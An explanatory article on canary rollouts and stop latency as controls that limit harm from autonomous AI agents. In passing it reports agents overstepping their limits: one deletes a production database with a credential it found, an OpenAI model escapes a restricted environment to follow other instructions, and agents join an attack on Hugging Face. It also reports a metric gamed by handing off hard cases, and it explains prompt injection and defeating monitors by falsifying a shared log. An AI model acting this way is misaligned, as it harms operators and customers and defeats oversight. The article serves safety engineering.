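# Canary rollout and revocation-to-stop latency as safety controls for autonomous AI agents

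## What are canary rollout and revocation-to-stop latency?

Canary rollout means giving a new version of a system a small share of the work first, and widening that share only if the version meets set criteria. Revocation-to-stop latency is the time between the command that withdraws a system's authority to act and the last change the system makes under that authority. Both matter for autonomous AI agents, which can edit records, send messages and spend money faster than a person can follow. A small rollout limits how much of the work a faulty agent touches, and a short latency limits how long it keeps acting after someone orders it to stop. Canary rollout comes from web operations, where engineers have used it for well over a decade. Measuring how long AI agents take to stop is a much newer practice, and its vocabulary has not settled.

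### Agents, tool calls and effects

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a practical definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside software or messaging other agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, adds that the system perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals set by a user. Operators worry most about agents in which an AI model carries out a task by calling tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step.

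The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding, turns some of that text into action. At each step the model writes a tool call, naming a tool and giving the details it needs, such as "update record 4417" and a new address. The scaffolding attaches a credential, a digital key that shows what the agent may do, and sends the request to an outside system. That system checks the credential and makes the change. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes its next call. The effect of a call is the change it makes in the outside system, so a call that only looks something up has no effect.

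An agent's action has a commit point between the request and the effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tests the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six agent frameworks, places it where the tool can no longer take the action back on its own, for example when a mail server has accepted an e-mail for delivery or a request has captured a payment. A stop command that arrives before the commit point can still prevent the effect. After that, the operator can only repair the damage with a new action, such as a refund or a correction.

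A "version" of an agent covers more than the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as six parts: the model, the prompt and policies, the stored memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on what the agent may do. Changing any of these can change behaviour, so an engineer who edits a line of the prompt has in effect released a new version. Some agents also rewrite their own prompts or memories, which can create a new version without any engineer releasing it.

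### Why a faulty agent differs from a faulty web page

A typical fault in a web page shows visitors an error message or a wrong price, and engineers can fix it for the next visitor by restoring the old version. An agent does most of its work in other systems, where its mistakes remain after the agent is stopped. The difference is one of degree, since a broken checkout page can also have lasting effects, such as charging a card twice.

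Speed is part of the difference. In *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, Raj relays the account of Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS. Crane wrote in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single call to its infrastructure provider. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another, alleged case, with a rate of about 466 files a second. A person can't notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene in nine seconds. Because the PocketOS deletion was a single call, a stop command could have helped only if it had arrived before that call.

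Agents also run as parallel copies, so a version that misinterprets a rule will make mistakes in every session that runs it. A single session may also carry out several tool calls at once, and Khan found frameworks in which pausing one call left the others running.

Delegated work can still have effects after the agent process that started it has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what one task can leave behind: subtasks on remote machines, queue entries, scheduled jobs, credentials passed to others, and operations that an outside provider has already prepared. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the digital identities of machines and AI systems, calls sub-agents a blind spot because a parent agent may have given them derived credentials. The instruction to stop can also be ambiguous, since "revoke this agent" might mean one credential,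 one run, or every sub-agent and running job (API Evangelist, 2026).

Agents can also work for long periods without anyone watching. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but that the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong, which makes the speed of a stop matter more. These figures describe one product early in 2026. By July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described models whose actions may unfold over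 hours, days or weeks.

Most of what agents do is harmless or repairable. Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Greater autonomy also does not seem to bring wholly new kinds of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* identifies 12 failure modes in the interaction between people and agents, and all 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, though the form of each changed with the level of autonomy.

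### Where canary rollout comes from

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large services, defines canarying as applying a change to only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result before going further. Engineers compare the part that receives the change, called the canary, with the rest of the service, called the control. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners once carried underground as an early warning, because toxic gas overcame the birds before it overcame people.

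*Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, lists "phased rollout" and "incremental rollout" as other names for canary rollout and credits Jez Humble and Dave Farley with describing it in their book *Continuous Delivery*. Engineers first put the new version on machines that no user can reach. They then route a few users to it, such as a random sample, the company's own employees or a single region, and add more as their confidence grows. If they find a problem, they send everyone back to the old version. Facebook used several canaries, the first of which was its own employees. The chat company IMVU used a system that automatically reversed a release whenever business figures worsened by a statistically significant amount.

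In Google's example of a canary rollout, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 1%, compared with 20% if it were released to all traffic. The overall rate hides how often the new version fails, so engineers have to track errors for each version separately.

Canary rollout can also be used for agents, but rollback (the return to the previous version) repairs less of the damage. It is almost a complete remedy on a website, but Lonkar notes that with an agent it restores the configuration without undoing irreversible actions in the outside world. The comparison with the mine also does not hold here, because the harm falls on the people whose records are in the canary share. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, nonetheless recommends canary rollout as the sixth stage of a release process for agents,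 with automatic rollback when leak alerts sound or the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal.

### From the fault to the last effect

Suppose a company runs 1,000 simultaneous sessions of an agent that edits customer records. Customers write in to change an address or a subscription, and the agent reads each message and makes the edit. Some edits also trigger a confirmation e-mail, which nobody can recall. A new version of the agent is due for release. Unknown to the company, it sometimes confuses two customers who have the same name. The company starts with 50 sessions, and the morning goes like this:

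| Time | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Fault begins | The company moves 50 sessions to the new version |
| 09:04:00 | First harmful effect | A session writes one customer's address into another's record |
| 09:19:00 | Detection | A monitor flags an unusual number of address changes |
| 09:25:00 | Decision | The engineer on duty concludes that the version must stop |
| 09:25:30 | Revocation command | She withdraws the version's credential |
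| 09:25:35 | Enforcement | Every server that checks the credential now refuses it |
| 09:26:10 | Last effect | An edit that a session had queued before the command reaches the database |

Revocation-to-stop latency is the time from the revocation command to the last effect, which is 40 seconds in this case. It excludes the four minutes when the fault was present but had done nothing, the 15 minutes between the first harmful effect and the alarm (detection time), and the six and a half minutes between the alarm and the command (decision time). It also excludes any days the company spends correcting records afterwards.

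The latency accounts for only 3% of the 22 minutes and 10 seconds between the first and last effects. The proportions are invented, but slow human steps are realistic. Okta, which sells identity-management software, describes its kill switch for AI agents as a manual action that is not triggered by policy violations or anomalous behaviour. When software issues the command by itself, the decision can take almost no time, and the latency becomes a larger share of the remaining time.

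Enforcement and the last effect are separate events because work may already be under way when the command arrives. In the example, the servers refused the agent's credential after five seconds, but the queue used its own login to deliver the edit, so the servers had no reason to refuse it. Deciding exactly when an agent has stopped is harder than it looks in the table, particularly when sub-agents and outside providers hold some of the work.

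### Other names for the stopping time

"Revocation-to-stop latency" is a descriptive phrase and not an established standard term. Several neighbouring names are in use, and they start or stop the clock at different events. NHIMG's *Revocation Latency* defines the term in its title and acknowledges that definitions vary across vendors. AEGIS, a published specification for governing AI agents, requires implementers to state a maximum "revocation propagation latency". Engineers who write about incidents have their own versions, such as the "containment latency" of tianpan.co's *The kill switch with a latency budget your incident never met* (2026). Security teams speak of time to contain, and often count from detection. Applied to the same morning, these names give very different figures:

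| Name | Clock starts | Clock ends | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation propagation latency (AEGIS) | Revocation command | Enforcement everywhere | 5 seconds |
| Revocation latency (NHIMG) | Decision | Access is gone | 35 seconds |
| Revocation-to-stop latency | Revocation command | Last effect | 40 seconds |
| Containment latency (tianpan.co) | Decision | The agent has actually stopped | 70 seconds |
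| Time to contain | Often detection | Containment | 7 minutes 10 seconds |

Even the second row depends on interpretation, since someone who counts the queued edit as remaining access would report 70 seconds. Readers therefore learn little from a published figure unless they know when the measurement started and ended. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), for example, reports a "revocation propagation delay" of at most 5.2 seconds, but that measurement ended when a gatekeeping program began to reject every request. It excluded work that the program had already let through.

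### Faulty, misdirected and compromised agents

The right way to stop an agent depends on why it is doing harm. In the example, the agent's new version is faulty and the previous one is safe to return to, so the company revokes the new version's authority, rolls back and repairs the records. Canary rollout suits this case best because the release introduces the fault.

A misdirected agent works as its designers built it but follows instructions hidden in something it reads. Security researchers call the hostile form prompt injection. For example, a customer's message might contain a hidden instruction to change the e-mail addresses on other accounts. Rollback may not help, since the old version could follow the same instruction. The canary stage may also miss the problem, because the message may arrive months after that stage ends. The company has to stop the sessions that have read the text,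 block the text, and perhaps withdraw the one permission that the attacker exploits. AEGIS provides for revoking a single session or a single capability.

An AI agent can be misdirected even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI told a model under internal evaluation to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that should have blocked it, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

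An agent is compromised when someone steals its credential and uses it from elsewhere. Shutting down the agent's sessions or rolling the agent back doesn't stop the thief. The company must invalidate the credential, and any derived from it, at every system that accepts them. This can take time. NHIMG gives the example of a disabled account whose certificate a cluster of servers keeps accepting until all of them have received the update.

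A real incident can fit more than one of these categories. By Crane's account, which Raj quotes, nobody had stolen anything from PocketOS, and the coding agent went wrong during a routine task. But the agent deleted the database with a credential it had found in an unrelated file, which the company had created for managing web domains. If someone had revoked only the agent's own credentials in time, the credential it found would still have worked.

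## How do rollout size and stopping time limit harm?

The calculation below uses rollout size and stopping time to find an upper limit on the number of harmful effects. Its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the two controls interact and do not predict what any real agent would do.

### An upper limit on harmful effects

Suppose a faulty session makes at most r harmful edits a minute. In t minutes it makes at most r × t of them, and n such sessions make at most n × r × t. The relevant time runs from the first harmful effect to the last, so it is the sum of detection time, decision time and stopping time (the revocation-to-stop latency). This gives:

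harmful effects ≤ exposed sessions × harmful actions per session per minute × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

This is an upper limit only if every input is a maximum. The number of sessions must be the largest number running the new version at any moment before the stop, and the rate must be the fastest at which a session can do harm. Average values give only a rough estimate of average harm, and the actual harm can be higher.

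Suppose the same company, which runs 1,000 sessions of an agent that edits customer records, moves only 10 sessions to the new version. Each of the 10 makes 6 harmful edits a minute. The company needs 20 minutes to detect the problem and 10 to decide what to do, and the last harmful edit arrives 2 minutes after the stop command. The 10 sessions make 60 harmful edits a minute, or 1,920 in 32 minutes, compared with 192,000 if the company had moved all 1,000 sessions.

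| Sessions | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Harmful edits | Of these, while stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 min | 10 min | 2 min | 192,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 20 min | 10 min | 2 min | 1,920 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 min | 10 min | 1 s | 1,801 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 s | none | 2 min | 150 | 120 |
| 10 | 30 s | none | 1 s | 31 | 1 |

Harm is proportional to the number of sessions, so a rollout one hundredth the size does one hundredth of the harm. The times taken to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the agents add together, so shortening the smallest of them changes little. If an operator needs half an hour to notice and decide, cutting the stop from two minutes to one second prevents 119 of 1,920 edits, or about 6%. If software detects the fault in 30 seconds and issues the stop command itself, the same improvement prevents 119 of 150 edits, or about 79%.

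### When detection depends on the number of mistakes

The table treats detection time as fixed, which suits a check that runs on a schedule, such as a comparison of records every 20 minutes. But monitors that examine each edit or rely on customer complaints take longer to detect a fault that produces fewer mistakes.

Suppose each harmful edit independently has a probability q of raising a flag. On average, about 1/q harmful edits then occur before the first flag. If q is 1 in 1,000, the company should expect about 1,000 harmful edits before it knows anything is wrong, whether 10 sessions or all 1,000 are running the new version. The smaller rollout takes about 17 minutes to reach that number, instead of 10 seconds.

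The rollout share limits only the harm done after the flag. If the company then needs 10 minutes to decide and 2 to stop, 10 sessions make another 720 harmful edits and 1,000 sessions make another 72,000. Adding the roughly 1,000 harmful edits made before the flag brings the totals to about 1,720 and 73,000, so a canary 100 times smaller than the full rollout reduces the harm by a factor of only 42. With an automatic stop that takes one second, the totals are about 1,001 and 1,100, and the canary reduces the harm by only about 9%. Nearly all the remaining harm comes before the flag, and only a monitor that catches a larger proportion of mistakes would reduce it. If q were 1 in 10, the company could expect a flag after about 10 harmful edits.

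These figures are averages, not limits. With q at 1 in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that about 3,000 or more harmful edits pass before the first flag. The figures also assume that detections are independent, which is optimistic because a monitor that misses one mistake will probably miss others of the same kind. If the monitor can't recognise the fault at all, q is zero and neither calculation gives a limit. The canary stage then ends without an alarm, the company widens the rollout, and the fault reaches every session.

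Rare faults can pass the canary stage in a similar way. If each session makes one harmful edit a day, 10 sessions make 10 in a day-long stage, and the chance that any of them is flagged is about 1%. A canary small enough to limit harm may therefore produce too few harmful edits to reveal the fault.

### Probability, severity and blast radius

Both calculations count every harmful edit as equally bad. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that does weigh the damage. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount at risk. The version for agents is:

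expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Federal Reserve employees wrote this preliminary paper in their own names, and its numbers are illustrative. The paper calculates the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps that could do harm. With the paper's ordinary value for financial harm, 0.4% a step, the probability is 4.7% for a 12-step session and 9.2% for a 24-step session. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but the formula gives slightly less than double. For a session under attack, the paper raises h to 18%, which makes the probability 91% over 12 steps.

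Severity depends on how much of the damage the operator can recover. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the size of the harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the probability that the operator detects the harm in time and then repairs it. If a company detects 90% of wrong addresses in time and can repair 80% of those, ψ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 28% of the damage remains. For a confirmation e-mail that the company cannot unsend, ψ is zero. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts or systems the agent can reach, including through permissions it does not normally use.

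A canary rollout reduces total harm by running fewer sessions, but it doesn't change these factors, which describe a single session. A faster stop reduces harm within a session by leaving the agent fewer steps, and narrower permissions do so by shrinking the blast radius.

Multiplying the averages of factors measured on an ordinary day will underestimate the harm, because the factors tend to rise together. A successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, suppress the logs that would reveal them and give the agent wider access at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions, with an attack in 3% of them. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true average was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack. The upper limit above has the same problem, because an attack that doubles the rate of harmful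 edits may also double the detection time, resulting in four times as many harmful edits before detection.

### A comparison with machine guards

Factory machines also keep moving for a moment after the signal to stop. ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), tells engineers how far from the danger to place a guard. A common guard is a light curtain, a row of light beams that signals the machine to stop when a hand breaks one of them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), the first edition, gives the minimum distance as:

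S = (K × T) + C

K is the speed at which the body approaches. T here is the time in seconds from when the sensor is triggered until the dangerous movement ends or the machine is otherwise safe, including the sensor's delay and the machine's stopping time. C is an extra distance for how far a hand can get before it triggers the sensor. The 2024 edition keeps K × T but replaces C with two supplements, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the machine-safety company Pilz. For arms, K is 2,000 millimetres a second, so if a machine is safe 0.2 seconds after the sensor is triggered, its light curtain must stand at least 400 millimetres away, plus any supplements.

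Engineers who follow ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) first determine the stopping time, T, and then use it to calculate the distance. When they measure T, they use the highest of 10 measurements, and they can add a supplement to allow for weakening brakes. If the resulting distance is not feasible, the standard requires them to change the design.

An operator of agents can work in the same order, first deciding how many harmful edits it could repair, then measuring how long it takes to detect, decide and stop, and then calculating the largest rollout that stays within that limit. If the company in the example could repair 500 edits, it could run 2 sessions with a total time of 32 minutes, 33 with two and a half minutes, or 161 with 31 seconds. If it could repair only 100 edits, even one session would be too many at 32 minutes, since that session could make 192. The company would have to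 respond faster or limit the agent in some other way before releasing it.

Nagaraj and Lee similarly derive that when an agent drifts toward a limit, detection and reaction together must take less time than the drift. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing would pass its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second needs about 35 checks to tell the drift from noise, so it reacts after about 3.5 seconds. The same monitor checking every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

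The comparison with machines makes agents look safer than they are in two respects. ISO has reliable figures, based on experience, for how fast people walk and reach, though they exclude running, jumping and falling. An agent's rate of harm has no such limit unless the operator sets one. An interrupted light beam is also much easier to detect than a plausible but wrong edit. Even for machines, a formula helps only if people apply it correctly. Strutt, a safety specialist at the sensor company Sick, writes that wrongly positioned devices are among the most common reasons machines fail compliance checks.

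### One irreversible act

The upper limit applies to the number of effects, so it is of little use when a single effect can cause the whole disaster, as in the PocketOS deletion. A canary still lowers the odds of such an act during the canary stage. If each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one per day, the daily chance of at least one is 0.1% with 10 sessions and 9.5% with 1,000. But the odds rise to the higher figure at full release unless the canary stage has revealed the danger in some other way.

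Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring during operation cannot change the probability of at least one irreversible act, however many monitors the operator adds and however quickly they react. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the act takes no time and that its likelihood depends only on the agent's permissions. Those assumptions are reasonable for a deletion that needs one call and comes without warning. They are less reasonable when an agent behaves strangely for ten minutes beforehand, because a monitor could then stop the agent before it acts.

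Remedies applied before the agent acts are more dependable. The operator can remove the permission, for instance by giving a coding agent no credential for the production database. It can also add a delay between the request and the commit point, which Nagaraj and Lee count as a design change rather than monitoring. In the example, a 32-minute hold would cover detection, decision and stopping, but only if the monitor examined requests while they waited and the stop command cancelled them. Few companies would accept such a delay on every edit. Human approval reduces irreversible acts but does not eliminate them. In one of the paper's simulations, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, yet about 660 irreversible transfers per million sessions still went through.

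### Harm that spreads after the agent stops

People and other programs may act on an agent's mistakes after the agent has stopped. A wrong address can pass from the customer database to the billing system and the warehouse, neither of which runs the faulty version. Counting only the exposed sessions then underestimates the harm.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spread through a smart-home test system. A planning agent wrote a device schedule with one corrupted entry, an assistant read it, and the assistant's memory carried the error into later requests. In the runs where the alert came late, 15 of 81 tasks already depended on the bad entry and 7 wrong commands had reached a lamp. Another 13 were still to come, the first of them 7.6 seconds later. Blocking the schedule at its source stopped every wrong command when the alert came before the assistant had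 read the schedule, but it stopped none of the remaining 13 when the alert came late.

Shutting down everything connected with the planner protected the lamp but also stopped the assistant. Zhan and colleagues propose a system that records what each agent reads. After an alert, it traces the bad entry forward and blocks only the actions that depend on it. In their own tests, it blocked all 13 commands while an unrelated agent kept working. Tracing works only if every exchange between agents passes through the software that keeps the record. The planning calculation allowed 400 milliseconds for a control command to take effect, but at the busiest site 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

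Operators can also divide agents into groups that do not read one another's output. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, each harmful event triggers η further events on average. If η is below 1, one initial event leads to 1/(1 − η) events in total, so an η of 0.5 doubles the harm and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. Splitting the agents into m isolated groups divides η by m. Two groups would reduce an η of 1.5 to 0.75, so each initial event would lead to four in total. The model assumes all agents influence one another equally. Real agents will not, but the result is still a reason to keep a canary's output away from other agents until someone has checked it.

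### Access beyond the canary's share

A canary rollout limits how much of the work an agent gets, but not necessarily its permissions. If the 10 sessions, 1% of the total, log in with a credential for the whole customer database, they can alter every record. An agent may also find more access on its own, as the PocketOS agent did. Zhan and colleagues cite a much larger case from July 2026, in which about 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

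The company can give the canary a credential that opens only its own share of the records. Sub-agents' access needs to be limited in the same way. In the system of Zhan and colleagues, a sub-agent receives only permissions that its parent also has, along with a deadline and a quota. The agents never hold device credentials, because software at each site checks their requests and carries them out. This makes it harder for an agent to pass on a credential, but it doesn't protect passwords left in files the agent can access.

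A cap on actions limits the number of harmful ones regardless of how long the agents run. If a company allows each session 20 edits, 10 sessions can make at most 200 harmful edits, even if nobody notices the fault for a month. The cap has to include sub-agents and replacement sessions, or an agent that reached it could continue through a new session. It also has to be high enough for ordinary work, so it would help much less if sessions often needed 200 edits. A cap on the number of actions does not prevent a single disastrous one, so the company also needs to limit the size of each action, for example by setting a maximum payment.

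### Faults that strike every copy at once

Canary rollout limits exposure only to faults that arrive with the new version. If the provider of the underlying AI model makes a faulty change for everyone, the fault reaches both the old and new versions. All 1,000 sessions are then exposed, and the limit in the example returns to 192,000 edits. Comparing the canary with the other sessions may not reveal the fault, because both go wrong in the same way, and rolling back does not remove it. A hidden instruction in a document that every session reads would have a similar effect.

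For a simulated group of 256 agents, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the reserve needed to cover all but the worst 1% of recoverable losses. When the agents failed independently, low losses from some offset high losses from others, and the reserve was $153 per agent. When the agents shared one underlying model, and therefore its faults, the reserve was $782 per agent.

An operator can reduce this exposure by pinning the model version where the provider allows it, so that any model change has to go through a canary stage, as other changes do. It can also keep a fallback that does not depend on the same model, and compare behaviour with fixed limits as well as with other sessions. Caps and narrow permissions still work because they don't depend on which copies are faulty. Extra monitors help only if they can fail independently. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same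 activity log, so falsifying that log defeats all five.

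## How is a canary release of an agent run, and what can it detect?

To run a canary release of an agent, the operator freezes the new version, tests it offline, runs it beside the old version without letting it change anything, and then gives it a small share of real work. After comparing the two versions, the operator expands the rollout, pauses it or rolls it back. In Lonkar's scheme, a version is a Candidate once it is frozen, Audit-passed once it meets the offline criteria, Canary while it does real work within limits, and Committed once it meets the canary criteria and becomes the normal version. If it fails at any point, the old version stays in use. Lonkar designed the scheme for agents that rewrite their own prompts or memories, and tested only its statistics, in a simulation without a real agent.

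### Freezing and testing the candidate

The operator freezes a version by fixing its whole configuration, from the model to the stored memory. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, also includes the packaged software the agent runs in and the policies that determine which actions need approval. The operator can then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the version changes, and attach it to every test result. Nubank, a company with more than 100 million users, gives separate version numbers to its customer-support agents' instructions, procedures, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory. According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), this lets engineers change and test one component at a time.

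The agent must not change itself during the canary stage, because the operator would then be observing a different version from the one that passed the tests. Lonkar treats each such change as a new candidate, unless the operator has a separately justified method for testing an agent that keeps learning. In the example of the company whose agent edits customer records, the agent could keep notes within one conversation but could not save lessons for later sessions.

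Offline tests compare the frozen version with the old one on the same tasks. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) also recommends testing under heavy load, for example to see whether agents crowd out human users. It cautions that no recorded workload fully matches live traffic.

The scoring can be wrong too, especially when an AI model acts as the judge. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns, each with 10 proposed updates, about half of them harmful. The simulated judge scored updates 0.25 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, so an update that lowered performance by 0.10 seemed to raise it by 0.15. A rule that used the judge's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. A rule that estimated the judge's error on a separate sample and corrected for it accepted none. But when that sample showed an error of only 0.05, the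 corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

### Running the candidate in shadow

In shadow mode, the new version receives the same requests as the old one, but only the old version's actions take effect. Software records what the new version would have done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a way to evaluate agents in production, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it before any live exposure in most safety-critical networks.

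A shadow test becomes less realistic after the agent's first suppressed action, so it is better at showing what the agent would do first than what would happen next. If the agent asks to change an address, the software has to return some answer. A false success message lets the agent continue, but when it next looks up the record, it will find the old address and may try again. A private copy of the database solves that problem, but the customer is still replying to the old version of the agent.

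### Estimating harm from logs

Old logs have the same limitation. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such logs can show about a change before anyone makes it. One change it studied adds a gate to a command-line agent. A second AI model scores the risk of each tool call, and the gate refuses any call that scores above a threshold. The agent can then try something else. The log shows exactly what the agent would do until the first refusal, but not what would happen afterwards, because nothing refused the agent's calls when the log was made.

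The researchers therefore saved the state of the test environment before high-risk steps. They reran the agent from those points, but only in episodes where the new gate would have intervened. Their log held 7,200 episodes. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke a set policy. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they were confident that the harm rate was at most 25% and the task success rate at least 37%.

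| | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, with reruns | Harm, in live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either gate. With the reruns, the rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, and the live runs led to the same decisions. With the log already available, the reruns needed half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide both gates, although the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards.

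Logs help much less when the model changes. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced all 99 logged episodes, but a new model reproduced none. Test results also depend on the starting conditions. When one agent handed its work to another, the second agent caused harm in 11.5% of live runs, 17.8% of tests started from a clean workspace, and about 12% of tests started from a saved copy of the handover.

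These experiments used test environments and agents from one family of models, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. Harm was also common. The estimates for the two gates came within 1.5 percentage points of the live results. That is accurate enough to be useful when the harm rate is 16% or 29%, but not to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

### Limits on the live canary

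*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. Share of traffic is a reasonable measure of exposure on a website, where each request usually involves a small, fixed amount of work. One request to an agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Lonkar lists other limits an operator can set. The values below are invented for the example company.

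| Limit | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1% of requests | Too many faulty sessions at once |
| Users | 500 chosen accounts | Errors spreading across all customers |
| Tools | Address edits, but no refunds | Actions the company cannot easily reverse |
| Tool calls | 20 per session | An agent repeating an action in a loop |
| Data | Records of the 500 accounts | One session altering the whole database |
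| Running time | 15 minutes | A session continuing unnoticed |
| Budget | $2 per session | A few very expensive calls |

The right limits depend on what the agent can do. Lonkar considers a traffic split sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. If an agent changes records or starts outside processes, shadow mode or human approval may be safer than letting it act freely. Changes that affect payments or access to sensitive data call for a smaller canary, a longer stage and more senior approval than changes to wording.

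Limits on the canary also restrict what it can detect. If the canary has no refund tool, it provides no evidence about how the agent handles refunds. Adding the tool later exposes customers to new agent behavior, even if the traffic share stays at 1%, so the company should treat that change as another stage of the rollout.

### Comparing the canary with the old version

The fairest comparison is between two groups that run at the same time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix randomly assigns a small portion of users or traffic either to the new version or to a control group running a copy of the old one. Random assignment matters because a canary of employees, or of customers in one region, may differ from the control group for reasons unrelated to the software. The groups also need to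 stay separate, because mistakes that spread from the canary to the control group shrink the difference between them.

Averages can hide a fault. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start, and the average can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer. An agent could likewise make a normal number of edits in most sessions and hundreds in a few. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. In the simplest case, with n independent observations, the observed share of sessions below any given value is within ε of the true share, with confidence 1 − α, where:

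ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, ε is about 7.8 percentage points for 300 sessions and 2.5 points for 3,000, so a small canary can miss a considerable change in behaviour.

That formula is valid for a single check, but engineers want to check often so they can stop a bad release early. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate, applying it 10 times at even intervals as the data accumulate raises the rate to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers repeated such tests, and they propose a sequential test instead. It allows a wider margin of error, so the overall false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level however often anyone checks. It can detect a large fault early, but may need more data than a single test to detect a small one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops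 a similar method for counts of events such as errors. The method would also suit counts of refused tool calls.

Some events, such as a single unauthorised payment, should stop the canary without any statistical test. One such payment would barely change an average score over thousands of sessions. Lonkar recommends separate, fixed limits for rare and severe events.

### What to monitor

Unauthorised actions are the most urgent signal. They include attempts the system refused, since these show what the agent might have done with wider access. Error rates reveal calls that failed, but a wrong address that the database accepts produces no error. The company can look for such mistakes by counting how often customers, staff or later sessions undo an edit, and by checking a random sample of edits by hand.

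A single measure of success is easy to misread. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its customer-satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to human staff, because only the easier cases are then counted. The operator therefore needs to see the transfer rate alongside satisfaction. At Nubank, offline scores correlated strongly with live measures of satisfaction and of how many requests needed no human help, but this does not show that offline tests can predict unauthorised actions.

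Whole sequences of actions matter because steps that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. An agent may have good reason to read a customer list and to send e-mail, but not to e-mail the list to a stranger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the agent's plan, the tools it selected, the details and results of each call, permission checks, approvals, human takeovers, and the exact version of each component. These records can contain private data, so they need redaction and access controls.

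The logs also have to show when harm happened. Zhao and colleagues tested a gate that ends an episode at the first high-risk call. With logs that marked harm at each step, they could certify that the gate would keep harm to at most 6.4% of episodes. When the logs showed only whether an episode had been harmful, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have stopped the agent before or after the harm.

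### Widening, holding and rolling back

The stage gate is the set of criteria for deciding what happens next. Lonkar advises operators to fix the criteria before the canary starts and to name someone with the authority to stop it. The operator moves a version that meets every criterion to a larger share and rolls back one that breaks a limit. If the results are inconclusive, the operator holds the rollout at its present size or returns to the old version. Collecting more data until the results look good would bring back the problem of repeated checks, unless the plan allowed for it or the test is sequential.

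Rollback is harder when sessions are still running, because sending new requests to the old version does not affect sessions that started on the new one. The company can reasonably let those sessions finish if they are only slow or expensive. If they are making harmful edits, it has to withdraw their authority and leave staff to sort out the half-finished tasks.

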